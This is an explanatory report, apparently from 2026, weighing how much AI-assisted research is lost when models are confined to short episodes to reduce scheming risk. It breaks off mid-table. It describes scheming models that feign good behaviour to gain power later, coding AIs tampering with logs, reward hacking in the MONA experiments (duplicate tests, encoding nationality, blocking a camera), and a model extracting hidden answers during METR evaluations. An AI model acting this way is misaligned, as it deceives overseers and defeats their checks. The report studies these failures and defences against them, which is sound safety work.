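# How Much Research Productivity Is Lost by Limiting AI Assistants to Short Tasks

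## What confining an AI to short episodes means, and why it is proposed

The short-episode restriction is a proposed AI safety policy under which developers train and use models only on short, self-contained tasks, and people combine the results into larger projects. In each task, or episode, the model receives an assignment, returns a result and keeps no state of its own afterwards. The policy aims to get useful research out of capable models while lowering the risk of scheming, in which a model behaves well in training or testing as a strategy for gaining power later.

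Much of the interest in the policy comes from people who want AI help with alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Research projects tend to run for months. People who stay with one remember which approaches failed and why, and they notice when an odd result from March explains a puzzle in June. A model that starts each task afresh can do neither unaided, so the policy reduces its research productivity.

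### Scheming and the reach of a model's goals

Developers first train a modern AI model to predict text. Later they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring process gives each attempt a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Training acts on the model's behaviour, so two models with different aims can behave the same way in training and earn the same reward.

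Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines at length how that could go wrong. His schemer resembles a job candidate who professes great excitement about widgets: the good behaviour is real enough, but it serves a purpose that the employer would not like. Some writers use the word more loosely, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) applies it to any covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Carlsmith's sense is narrower and has three prerequisites:

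- Situational awareness: the model understands that it is a model in training and knows roughly what earns reward.
- Beyond-episode goals: the model wants things to turn out a certain way later on, once the episode has ended.
- A power-seeking motive for performing well: the model expects high reward now to bring more power later, to itself or to other AIs, and so to serve those goals.

Training an AI on short tasks can affect how far ahead its goals extend. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to collect gold coins within a ten-minute window. It might come to want coins only within those ten minutes, or it might want them for all time, since both goals can earn the same reward. A model with the first goal gains nothing by biding its time, because power a year from now is worthless to it, but one that wants coins for all time has a reason to cooperate until it is free to act.

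Training on short episodes puts no direct pressure on a model to care about what happens after the episode, and it works against any model that gives up reward now for a distant benefit. Developers can strengthen this second effect by offering the model chances to trade coins now for more coins later, and penalising it when it accepts. Carlsmith warns that this works best before the model has situational awareness, because a scheming model that recognises the test may refuse the trade.

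Carlsmith thinks long training episodes make a model somewhat more likely to develop long-range goals. A model that has practised for month-long stretches will be more used to reasoning about distant consequences, and those habits may make such goals easier to form. He calls part of this argument a hazy intuition. His gut estimate was a chance of about 25% that a somewhat-better-than-human model would scheme if trained by ordinary methods on varied, long-horizon, real-world tasks. He names shorter-horizon training as one of the fairly simple ways to reduce that chance.

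*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) found that a test model with a long-run goal and some related traits schemed more after ordinary training, while a control model without them mostly did not. In June 2026, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that developers would currently run reinforcement learning over a week or a month at most. By default, he therefore expected a model that grabs whatever reward it can get within that span.

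Such a model can still do harm, for example by cheating on the task or tampering with whatever measures its success. But it has no stake in being deployed, so it has little reason to hide its character from testers, and it has no motive to work with other copies of itself towards a distant goal. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about models that pursue reward for its own sake, makes this argument. It tentatively gives a 55% chance that such a model cares only about the present episode and a 45% chance that its concern reaches further. With odds that close, short training looks like a way to lower the risk but not to eliminate it.

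### What the policy asks of a researcher

A researcher might suspect that a method for detecting when language models lie works only on the models its inventors tested. If she can use AI only in short episodes, she first asks a model whether anyone has applied such a lie detector to a different model from the one it was developed on. The model returns a list of papers, and she decides that one earlier result matters. She then starts a new run, describes that result, and asks for a single experiment. She uses separate runs to look for bugs in the code and to criticise the draft write-up. Each run has only the information from other runs that she passes on, and she decides what to ask next and when to drop the idea. Without the restriction, she could give the AI her initial suspicion and get a paper back some days later.

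No one has settled what counts as "short", partly because the length of a training episode, the time a person would need to do a task, and how far into the future a model's goals extend are separate quantities.

A developer can also apply the limit during training, where it affects which goals the model acquires, or only during deployment, where it leaves those goals unchanged. If a company trains a model over month-long episodes and then lets customers use it for an hour at a time, the model keeps any long-range goal it picked up in training, and the limit only narrows what it can do to pursue that goal. That restriction still has some value. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gives long-running models more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and that the company paused internal access to one such model after seeing failures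 that its existing tests had missed.

The opposite arrangement, short training followed by long deployment, would reduce research productivity much less, since the model could stay with a project. Its safety would depend on the model's goals not changing after training. According to the LessWrong post, they might change, because notes passed from one run to the next could lead a model whose goals concern only the present episode to develop goals about later ones.

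The full short-episode restriction covers both training and deployment. The deployment limit creates the handoffs and the extra human work. The training limit may also make a model worse at long projects, because it was not trained on them, but this matters little while nobody gives it one.

### The firm with a human chief executive

The argument that short-horizon AI could be enough for most purposes predates the current generation of agents. In November 2022, Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* distinguished AI systems by whether their goals are short-term or long-term. Systems with short-term goals produce work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as software, a bridge design or a scientific paper, while those with long-term goals set strategy, which nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out.

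Barak and Edelman then imagined two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. They argued that fears of losing control to AI are justified only if powerful systems with long-term goals both exist and dominate in several key domains, so that any company or country restricting itself to short-term AI would be at a severe disadvantage. They doubted this would happen, mainly because the world is hard to predict. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin over days, but the margin shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. If business strategy is similar, extra intelligence helps a great deal in engineering but rather little in running a company.

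Their supporting data were weaker. They cited scores from Swedish army entrance tests, on which the chief executives of large firms averaged 6.7 and medical doctors 7.4, as evidence that long-range decisions demand less raw cognitive skill. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that one can learn almost nothing from such figures, since executives also need experience and other abilities that the tests don't measure, and firms don't select executives perfectly. Yet he agreed that AI would probably have a comparative advantage in short-term, well-scoped decisions. He also thought that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could significantly delay when alignment failures become fatal, though not indefinitely.

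The argument has a gap when applied to research. Barak and Edelman class a scientific paper as a short-term product, and a finished paper can stand on its own. Choosing which papers to write over three years looks much more like strategy. But getting from a vague idea to a finished paper may take months of false starts, and their division between short-term products and strategy does not show which firm would do that work better. They also wrote when reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings. By July 2026, OpenAI was describing long-running models that could solve difficult, open-ended problems.

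### Carlsmith's answer for alignment research

Carlsmith asked whether alignment work requires models with long-term goals, a narrower question than Barak and Edelman's. He expected strong commercial pressure to build such models, because companies want help with aims like a year's profit. Even training a model to be harmless involves consequences beyond the present conversation, since a developer wants it to refuse help with a bomb that will go off in ten years. But Carlsmith concluded that in many cases alignment work does not require models with long-term goals.

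The fields he had in mind include interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods for supervising and monitoring AI systems, the general science of deep learning, and designs for AI that people could understand and control more easily. Within them he listed work that a short-horizon model could do:

- writing research papers, with people and other AIs supervising over fairly short timescales
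- suggesting and running relatively short experiments
- looking over a codebase and pointing out bugs
- carrying out short security tests and red-teaming, which means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses.

People would handle the distant future themselves, by thinking through what a model's proposals might lead to. Carlsmith also argued that a model with purely short-term goals can serve a long-term plan if its overseers can recognise a good next step, even one they could not have thought of. His example was a plan to make a billion dollars within a year.

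Most items on the list are pieces of work that someone can check soon after delivery. "Writing research papers" is the exception, because it may include nearly all the work of a project. Carlsmith offered the list as a judgement about what is possible and did not measure how much of a field's progress such pieces would account for. He then named four reasons why a reader might remain pessimistic.

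Rewarding good next steps fails if safety depends on work so hard that people cannot supervise it, because nobody can tell which steps are good. Carlsmith noted that an AI that aims only to get its plans approved would then produce plans that look good but do not work, which is a milder failure than producing plans optimised for a takeover. In a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he was most hopeful about research that people can evaluate through experiments and formal methods.

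Developers may also lack control over which goals a model ends up with, even if its tasks are short. Christiano's reply to Barak and Edelman describes one way this could happen. A developer judges an AI's code by how it performs in the first hour after release, and the AI learns to tamper with the logs. Someone notices weeks later, and the developer adds the incident to the training data as an example of what to avoid. The model may then learn not to tamper with the logs, or it may learn to avoid only tampering that someone would later catch. In the second case, it has acquired a longer-range goal even though every task was short.

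Even a successful short-horizon agent may be easy to convert into a long-horizon one. A few lines of code that feed each result back in as the next task might be enough. Carlsmith agreed with this worry, but added that having a dangerous use does not make a powerful tool as hard to align as a system with long-term goals of its own.

Finally, the method may not be competitive. A group that keeps to short episodes might do the necessary work, but more slowly than a group that trains long-horizon models directly. Carlsmith called this a fair concern but did not estimate how large the slowdown would be. He thought people might well train long-horizon models anyway. The rest of this report is mainly about competitiveness, which requires comparing the two approaches.

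### The loss as a ratio

The share of research productivity that survives the restriction is

**research output under the restriction ÷ research output with the same models unrestricted**

Output here means valid results, weighted by importance. The comparison holds calendar time, people and computing budget fixed. Where the restriction covers training, "the same models" must mean models that start from the same text-prediction stage, since their later training differs. If a group would complete ten equally valuable projects in a year with unrestricted models and completes six under the restriction, the ratio of restricted to unrestricted output is 0.6 and the loss is 40%.

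The ratio compares a group's output under the restriction with its output using unrestricted AI, not with its output using no AI. If unrestricted models multiplied a group's output by ten, a ratio of 0.3 would mean a loss of 70%, but the group would still produce three times what it did before it had AI. The ratio could exceed 1 if short, checkable work prevented enough errors to make up for the output lost to handoffs. It can also change while the rule stays the same. If models improve faster at long projects than at short tasks, the ratio falls and the restriction removes a larger share of output each year.

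## Episode length, task length and goal horizon are three different things

Comparing restricted with unrestricted research output requires knowing what the restriction limits. "Short" can refer to any of three quantities:

- Training episode length is the stretch of behaviour over which training rewards a model, and so gives it reason to trade present reward for later reward.
- Human-time task length is how long a skilled person would need for the task, whatever time the model takes.
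- Goal horizon is how far into the future the outcomes lie that the model itself cares about.

Suppose a researcher asks a model to reproduce a small published experiment. A skilled engineer would need eight hours, and the model finishes in twenty minutes. Its developer trained it on thirty-minute episodes, giving a reward at the end of each and then wiping the workspace. The human-time task length is eight hours and the training episode length is thirty minutes, but neither determines the goal horizon. The model's goal may be only to pass the experiment's checks before the episode ends. It may instead be to have many copies of itself running in ten years, in which case the model may do good work now because good work gets it deployed.

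Each quantity can change while the other two stay where they were:

| Change to the example | Training episode length | Human-time task length | Goal horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 30 minutes |
| Faster chips let the model fit a bigger task into each run | 30 minutes | 80 hours | 30 minutes |
| The developer rewards each run for results seen a week later | 1 week | 8 hours | 30 minutes |
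| The model picks up a lasting goal during training | 30 minutes | 8 hours | 10 years |

In practice, episode length, task length and goal horizon affect one another. For instance, delaying the reward by a week would put pressure on a model whose goal covers only the next half hour, though that pressure may or may not change the goal.

The twenty minutes of running time is a separate figure that depends heavily on hardware. The evaluation organisation METR states its time horizons in human time, so a 50% time horizon of eight hours does not mean the model runs for eight hours or plans that far ahead. The model in the example does 24 hours of human work per hour. A one-hour limit on runs would therefore still allow three working days of human work in each run. If the model could keep up that rate, it would finish a month's project of 160 working hours in under seven hours.

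### The episode that training incentivises

Even training episode length is easy to get wrong, because developers use the word "episode" loosely. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* separates two meanings. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, after which the developer gives a reward. The incentivised episode is the period after an action over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring the consequences. Its length depends on how late a consequence can arrive and still affect how training adjusts the model. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode cannot exceed six months, though it may be far shorter.

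Episode length and goal horizon can differ without anyone intending it. Carlsmith imagines an agent that each day either takes 1 unit of reward for itself or gives 10 units to the next day's agent. The developer treats each day as an episode and expects the agent to take the 1 unit every time. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested simple agents on a game of this type, using algorithms set to ignore all future reward. Some agents learned the selfish choice, as intended. But with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, two of five agents in one set of runs learned to cooperate almost 90% of the time. An agent that has been cooperating usually starts the day with reward passed on from the day before, so Q-learning assigns cooperation a high value.

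Selection between models can have the same effect. Krueger and colleagues also trained groups of learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was short-sighted, but cooperation appeared again because the selection step responded to the later effects of their actions. In simple tests, they removed the incentive by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier actions, but this did not work well in their simulated news recommender. Carlsmith thinks that this kind of outer selection may often exert much weaker pressure than the main training algorithm.

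Confusing the two meanings undermines the safety argument for short episodes. By definition, training puts no direct pressure on a model to look past the incentivised episode, but developers have to check whether the same is true of the intuitive episode. If a developer caps runs at an hour but lets the next day's results feed into the reward, the protection applies only beyond about a day, though the developer may believe it applies beyond an hour.

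In current coding agents, the incentivised episode can easily be longer than it looks. Composer, a model from the software company Cursor, works until its text reaches a fixed length, writes a summary of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), and carries on from the summary. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that the final reward applies to everything the model wrote along the way, including the summaries. The incentivised episode is therefore the whole chain, which ran to 170 turns on one hard problem, even though each stretch looks like a short episode ending in a handover note. Training the model to write its own summaries halved the errors caused by shortening the text, compared with using a carefully written summarising prompt. So the training that reduces handover errors also lengthens the incentivised episode.

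Cursor also turns users' interactions with its model into reward signals and can produce an updated version every five hours. If a complaint a user makes the next morning lowers the reward for the run that caused it, the incentivised episode extends overnight.

Other researchers reward models across episodes on purpose. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a model three attempts at each task and let it write notes between them. They credited actions in the first attempt with 60% of the reward from the second and 36% of the reward from the third. The model learned to explore early and use what it found in later attempts. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. *MAGE* (2026) describes a similar scheme for games against other agents.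 Jiang and colleagues call each attempt an episode, yet their training rewards a model for doing worse in one episode to do better in a later one, which a short-episode restriction is supposed to discourage.

### How short episodes can still produce distant goals

Even if a developer measures the incentivised episode correctly and keeps it short, the model may still acquire a long-range goal, because a short episode removes only the direct pressure towards one. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for a few billion years and so cannot have selected for concern about the next trillion, although some people have that concern. A long-range goal might even earn more reward in the short run. If "collect coins" is a simpler goal than "collect coins for ten minutes", it may leave the model more capacity for collecting coins.

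Developers also have reasons to give models long-term goals deliberately. A company that wants a model to raise its profit over a year cannot wait for thousands of year-long training episodes, but it can reward short-term behaviour that looks likely to raise profit. Carlsmith points out that this could teach the model either to please the assessor or to care about next year's profit.

Harmlessness training has a similar structure. In Carlsmith's example, a model that helps with a bomb set to go off in ten years loses reward within minutes. The model might learn a rule against such requests, with no view about the future, or it might learn to care whether people get hurt at any date. Most people would welcome the second goal, but its horizon is unlimited, and this would not be apparent from the short conversations used in training. Carlsmith also worries that judgements about distant effects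 are noisy. An assessor may be able to tell that a model's plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will do a lot of harm to others along the way. The noisier the judgement, the harder it is to instil the intended long-range goal rather than a similar but dangerous one.

Christiano's example of a coding AI that tampers with logs to look good in its first hour shows how the goal horizon could lengthen even if nobody wants it to. The developer can judge the code without running it, or can run it and see how it does. Competition favours running the code because that is a very effective test, but this test also rewards code that hides problems or fakes user reports.

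Once the developer trains against tampering discovered weeks later, the incentivised episode grows from an hour to several weeks, though the developer may still think of it as an hour. Training against tampering discovered after a year lengthens it again. Christiano likens this to overfitting, in which a system learns the test rather than the subject.

The shift toward long-term goals can happen without any retraining. If 95% of AI systems have short-term goals and 5% have long-term ones, the 95% may be caught because they take quick opportunities to cheat. Developers would then discard them and keep the 5% with long-term goals.

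Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept to roughly the methods of 2022. Faked results cost companies money, so they have a motive to deal with it, and he noted that developers can quickly train away any fault common enough to hurt profits. But that training lengthens the horizon. A developer determined to keep the incentivised episode at an hour would have to leave faults discovered after that hour out of the training data, giving up one of the easiest ways to correct its model.

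### MONA: foresight from an overseer

A model trained without delayed reward needs another source of foresight to do useful long work. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind proposed that an overseer provide it. They designed the method to counter reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, such as blocking a sensor and then doing something the sensor would have caught.

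Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that maximise the present reward plus all the reward expected to follow:

**reward now + expected total of (γ × reward at the next step + γ² × reward at the step after + …)**

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. MONA removes everything after the first term and adds a single judgement in its place:

**reward now + overseer's approval now**

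Training then goes as follows:

1. The developer divides the work into steps small enough for an overseer to judge.
2. The model takes a step.
3. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, scores how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model using the score for that step alone.
5. The model takes its next step, and no reward from it flows back to the earlier one.

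A model trained this way can still carry out a long plan if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. It has no incentive to set up a trick that would benefit it only later, because the setup earns no reward when it happens. This goes further than rewarding a good process, because a developer can score every step and still let reward flow back from later steps to earlier ones, as Rohin Shah, one of the method's developers, explained in the discussion of Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), *MONA managed myopia with approval feedback*.

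The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both the same feedback in each main comparison. In one environment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward during training, but its code did better on separate tests that neither agent had seen.

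In the loan environment, a model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to write more negative summaries for some nationalities. It scored almost perfectly and rarely triggered a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. On a scale from −1 to 1, the best possible score without using nationality was 0.4, and MONA came close to that.

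The third environment was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, but could score twice by first blocking a camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the team's released data. The ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

MONA thus earned less measured reward in all three environments, but the reward it missed came from cheating. The experiments do not show how much honest performance it would lose on a research project, where the loss would come from good ideas that an overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and MONA would struggle to learn such a move. The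 team proved that MONA finds the best possible policy if the overseer's approval is perfect, so its performance depends heavily on the overseer's judgement. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

The researchers also let the agent on the grid optimise over more than one step. Longer optimisation tended to improve performance, especially when approval was noisy, but it also made cheating more likely. Basing approval on outcomes removed MONA's protection against cheating altogether. When the researchers scored loan summaries by the outcome of a decision made by a fixed copy of the model, the agent went back to encoding nationality. A developer using MONA therefore could not train a model on whether the research it proposed eventually succeeded.

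Follow-up work is limited. In *MONA three month later*, the developers report that MONA could train a grid agent out of cheating even when it already cheated habitually at the start. Heath replaced the perfect overseer on the grid with a simple learned one. His best agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He had trained it for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so his result is weak evidence about both MONA's safety and its effect on performance. Shah said that the original team had tried more realistic settings but had found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models.

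MONA separates the quantities in the table unusually clearly. It cuts the training episode to one step without limiting the length of the task. It does not set the goal horizon, and its developers acknowledge that it does not directly address cases where a model learns the wrong goal, the usual route to scheming. An overseer who approves steps for their distant benefits may even encourage a model to adopt those benefits as goals, as in Carlsmith's example of the company's profit.

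### Which length to limit

The goal horizon is what matters for preventing scheming, however much human work the model completes within it. Developers cannot set a goal horizon directly, so they have to restrict the incentivised training episode, which gives them only imperfect control. As well as capping the length of each run, they must also stop later events from affecting training through rewards shared along a chain of runs, selection between models, or incidents discovered weeks afterwards.

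How much research is lost depends mainly on human-time task length, meaning the largest piece of work a model may complete before someone else has to take over. A 160-hour project needs at least twenty pieces if the limit is eight human hours, and at least two if the limit is eighty. Training episode length affects output less directly, by determining how much practice the model gets at long work and whether it can learn from delayed results.

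A cap on clock time would therefore prevent less research as models become faster, because more human work would fit into each run. But Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step well below the size that would let a model do unacceptable harm, and they warn that this could severely constrain strongly superhuman systems. A faster and more capable model can do more research in an hour, but also more damage. If the safe running time shrinks faster than the model speeds up, the model will be limited to smaller pieces of research.

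## How long agents can work and how long research takes

Limiting AI models to tasks that would take a human less than a set time doesn't reduce research productivity while the models fail at everything longer. Once they succeed at longer tasks, the loss depends on how much of research consists of such tasks. Evaluators have measured in some detail what models can complete, mainly on software problems, but they have far less data on how research projects divide into tasks of different lengths.

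### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR explained when it introduced the measure that agents (models running in software that lets them use tools) had more trouble stringing many actions together than with single actions. Task length therefore seemed a useful guide to difficulty.

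METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate if METR has no reliable times.
2. An agent attempts each task six times. Most of the scoring is automatic, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
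3. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/H)^β)**

where t is the task's length in human time, H is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

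Each task has to be a single piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as separate one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand. By this definition, a research project could involve 500 hours of work but no task longer than a day.

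The human times come from people who are new to the task. METR likens a two-hour task to work that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would need less time. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

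### The latest figures

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. On the new set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file, gives the corrected doubling time as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

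The longest horizon in that file is 17.4 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already called the enlarged task set nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, for much the same reasons.

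METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 but gave no firm estimate of its time horizon. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if METR discards the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if those runs count as successes.

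METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and models remained weaker at work that called for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same report, the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

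The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the normal variation between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

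Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

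### A constant chance of failure

A 50% time horizon does not by itself give the chance of success on shorter or longer tasks. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human-time work, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each second. Success then halves with every additional H of task length:

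**chance of success = 2^(−t/H)**

An agent with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 94% of one-hour tasks, 79% of four-hour tasks and 6% of forty-eight-hour tasks.

If this were right, dividing long tasks into short ones would be very attractive. Suppose a 48-hour task divides cleanly into one-hour pieces, and someone can check each piece perfectly without any time or effort. The agent would need about 51 one-hour attempts, including repeats of failed pieces. If nobody could check anything before the end, it would need an average of 16 attempts at the whole task, or 768 hours of work measured in human time.

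METR's 80% horizons provide a test. In Ord's model, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon, whatever the agent. The measured values, as Metavert gives them from METR's file, are all lower than that:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
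| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

For most of these models, the prediction is within the measured figure's wide confidence interval. The predictions for all six are off in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than six independent errors would be, because METR tested the models on the same tasks. The prediction for Opus 4.6 is off by the most, and that model's measured 50% figure may be too high. In the discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the speed of the trend, readers noticed that Opus 4.6's 80% figure was on the earlier trend line while its 50% figure had jumped.

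Taken at face value, the two measured horizons for Opus 4.6 imply a much flatter success curve than Ord's constant failure rate does, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. Putting the horizons into METR's formula gives success rates of about 81% for one-hour tasks, 66% for four-hour tasks and 30% for 48-hour tasks. The 48-hour estimate is well beyond the range METR considers reliable.

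The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR looked at the results of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random and could happen at any minute, repeated attempts would give mixed results on nearly all the tasks.

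This weakens the case for splitting long tasks into short pieces. Checking and repeating short pieces works well against random errors, but it does little when the model cannot do one of the steps. Someone would have to find that step and do it another way.

### How long research takes

A research project lasts months, but some of that time goes to meetings, other work and waiting for computers. Reliable figures for the hours of work in a machine learning paper are scarce, but the PaperBench benchmark (2025) gives some idea of how long the experimental part takes. People with doctoral training in machine learning tried to reproduce recent conference papers from scratch, and after 48 hours of work the best attempts had earned about 41% of the marks. These people already knew which idea worked and what the results should look like, which the original researchers would have needed extra time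 to find out.

The same benchmark suggests that much of the work comes in small pieces. Its marking scheme divides 20 papers into 8,316 requirements, about 400 per paper, and most would each take less than a day. But the requirements share code and data, and an early mistake can spoil many of them, so their number does not show how many could be given to workers who know nothing about the rest.

Companies have begun to measure agents on their own research work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Udinmwen (2026), a second OpenAI report in November found that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of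 complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

A success rate of 46% at two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly that length, far below the working week reported from METR's new tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found a similar gap at 80% success. He estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities, and these were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

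Part of this gap may come from different ways of judging task length. METR times people who are new to the codebase, whereas a company's staff may estimate how long a colleague who knows it would take, so the same task could count as two hours inside the company and a day at METR. That difference would hardly explain a factor of 33. The rest probably comes from the messiness of real research and errors in converting index scores into time horizons.

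A one-day cap prevents a lot of research if agents can finish a week's work in one go. If they can complete only half of the three-hour tasks that researchers actually have, the cap excludes little that they could have done reliably.

### What longer runs add when a task has a score

The best evidence on the value of extra time comes from metric-driven tasks, in which an automatic score immediately shows whether a change helped. METR's RE-Bench compared agents and human experts on seven machine learning engineering problems in 2024. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 2024 agents made quick progress and then gained little from extra time, so stopping them early would have made little difference to their results.

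Agents now run for much longer. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of coding agents a topic or a whole field in the physical sciences or optimisation theory, and told them to make useful progress and not stop. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, draft papers and formal proofs that the two researchers would need months to review them. This shows that agents can keep working for weeks, but it is hard to tell from the drafts how much the last week of work added to the first.

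A speed-run makes the comparison easier because the same score applies every day. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect launched 153 runs with 18 models. Each agent had to find a way to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. It started with a method that needed 3,290 steps and the information that a better one existed. The best result claimed by a human was 2,600 steps. The agents had eight powerful graphics processors and no internet access, and a new record counted only if it held up on average over eight training runs.

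The table shows the best run from each of several leading models, after 24 hours and at the run's last improvement. The percentages in the middle columns are shares of the 690-step gap between the starting method and the human record.

| Model | Time of last record | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed at the end | Share of final gain made in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 8.7 days | 41% | 82% | 50% |
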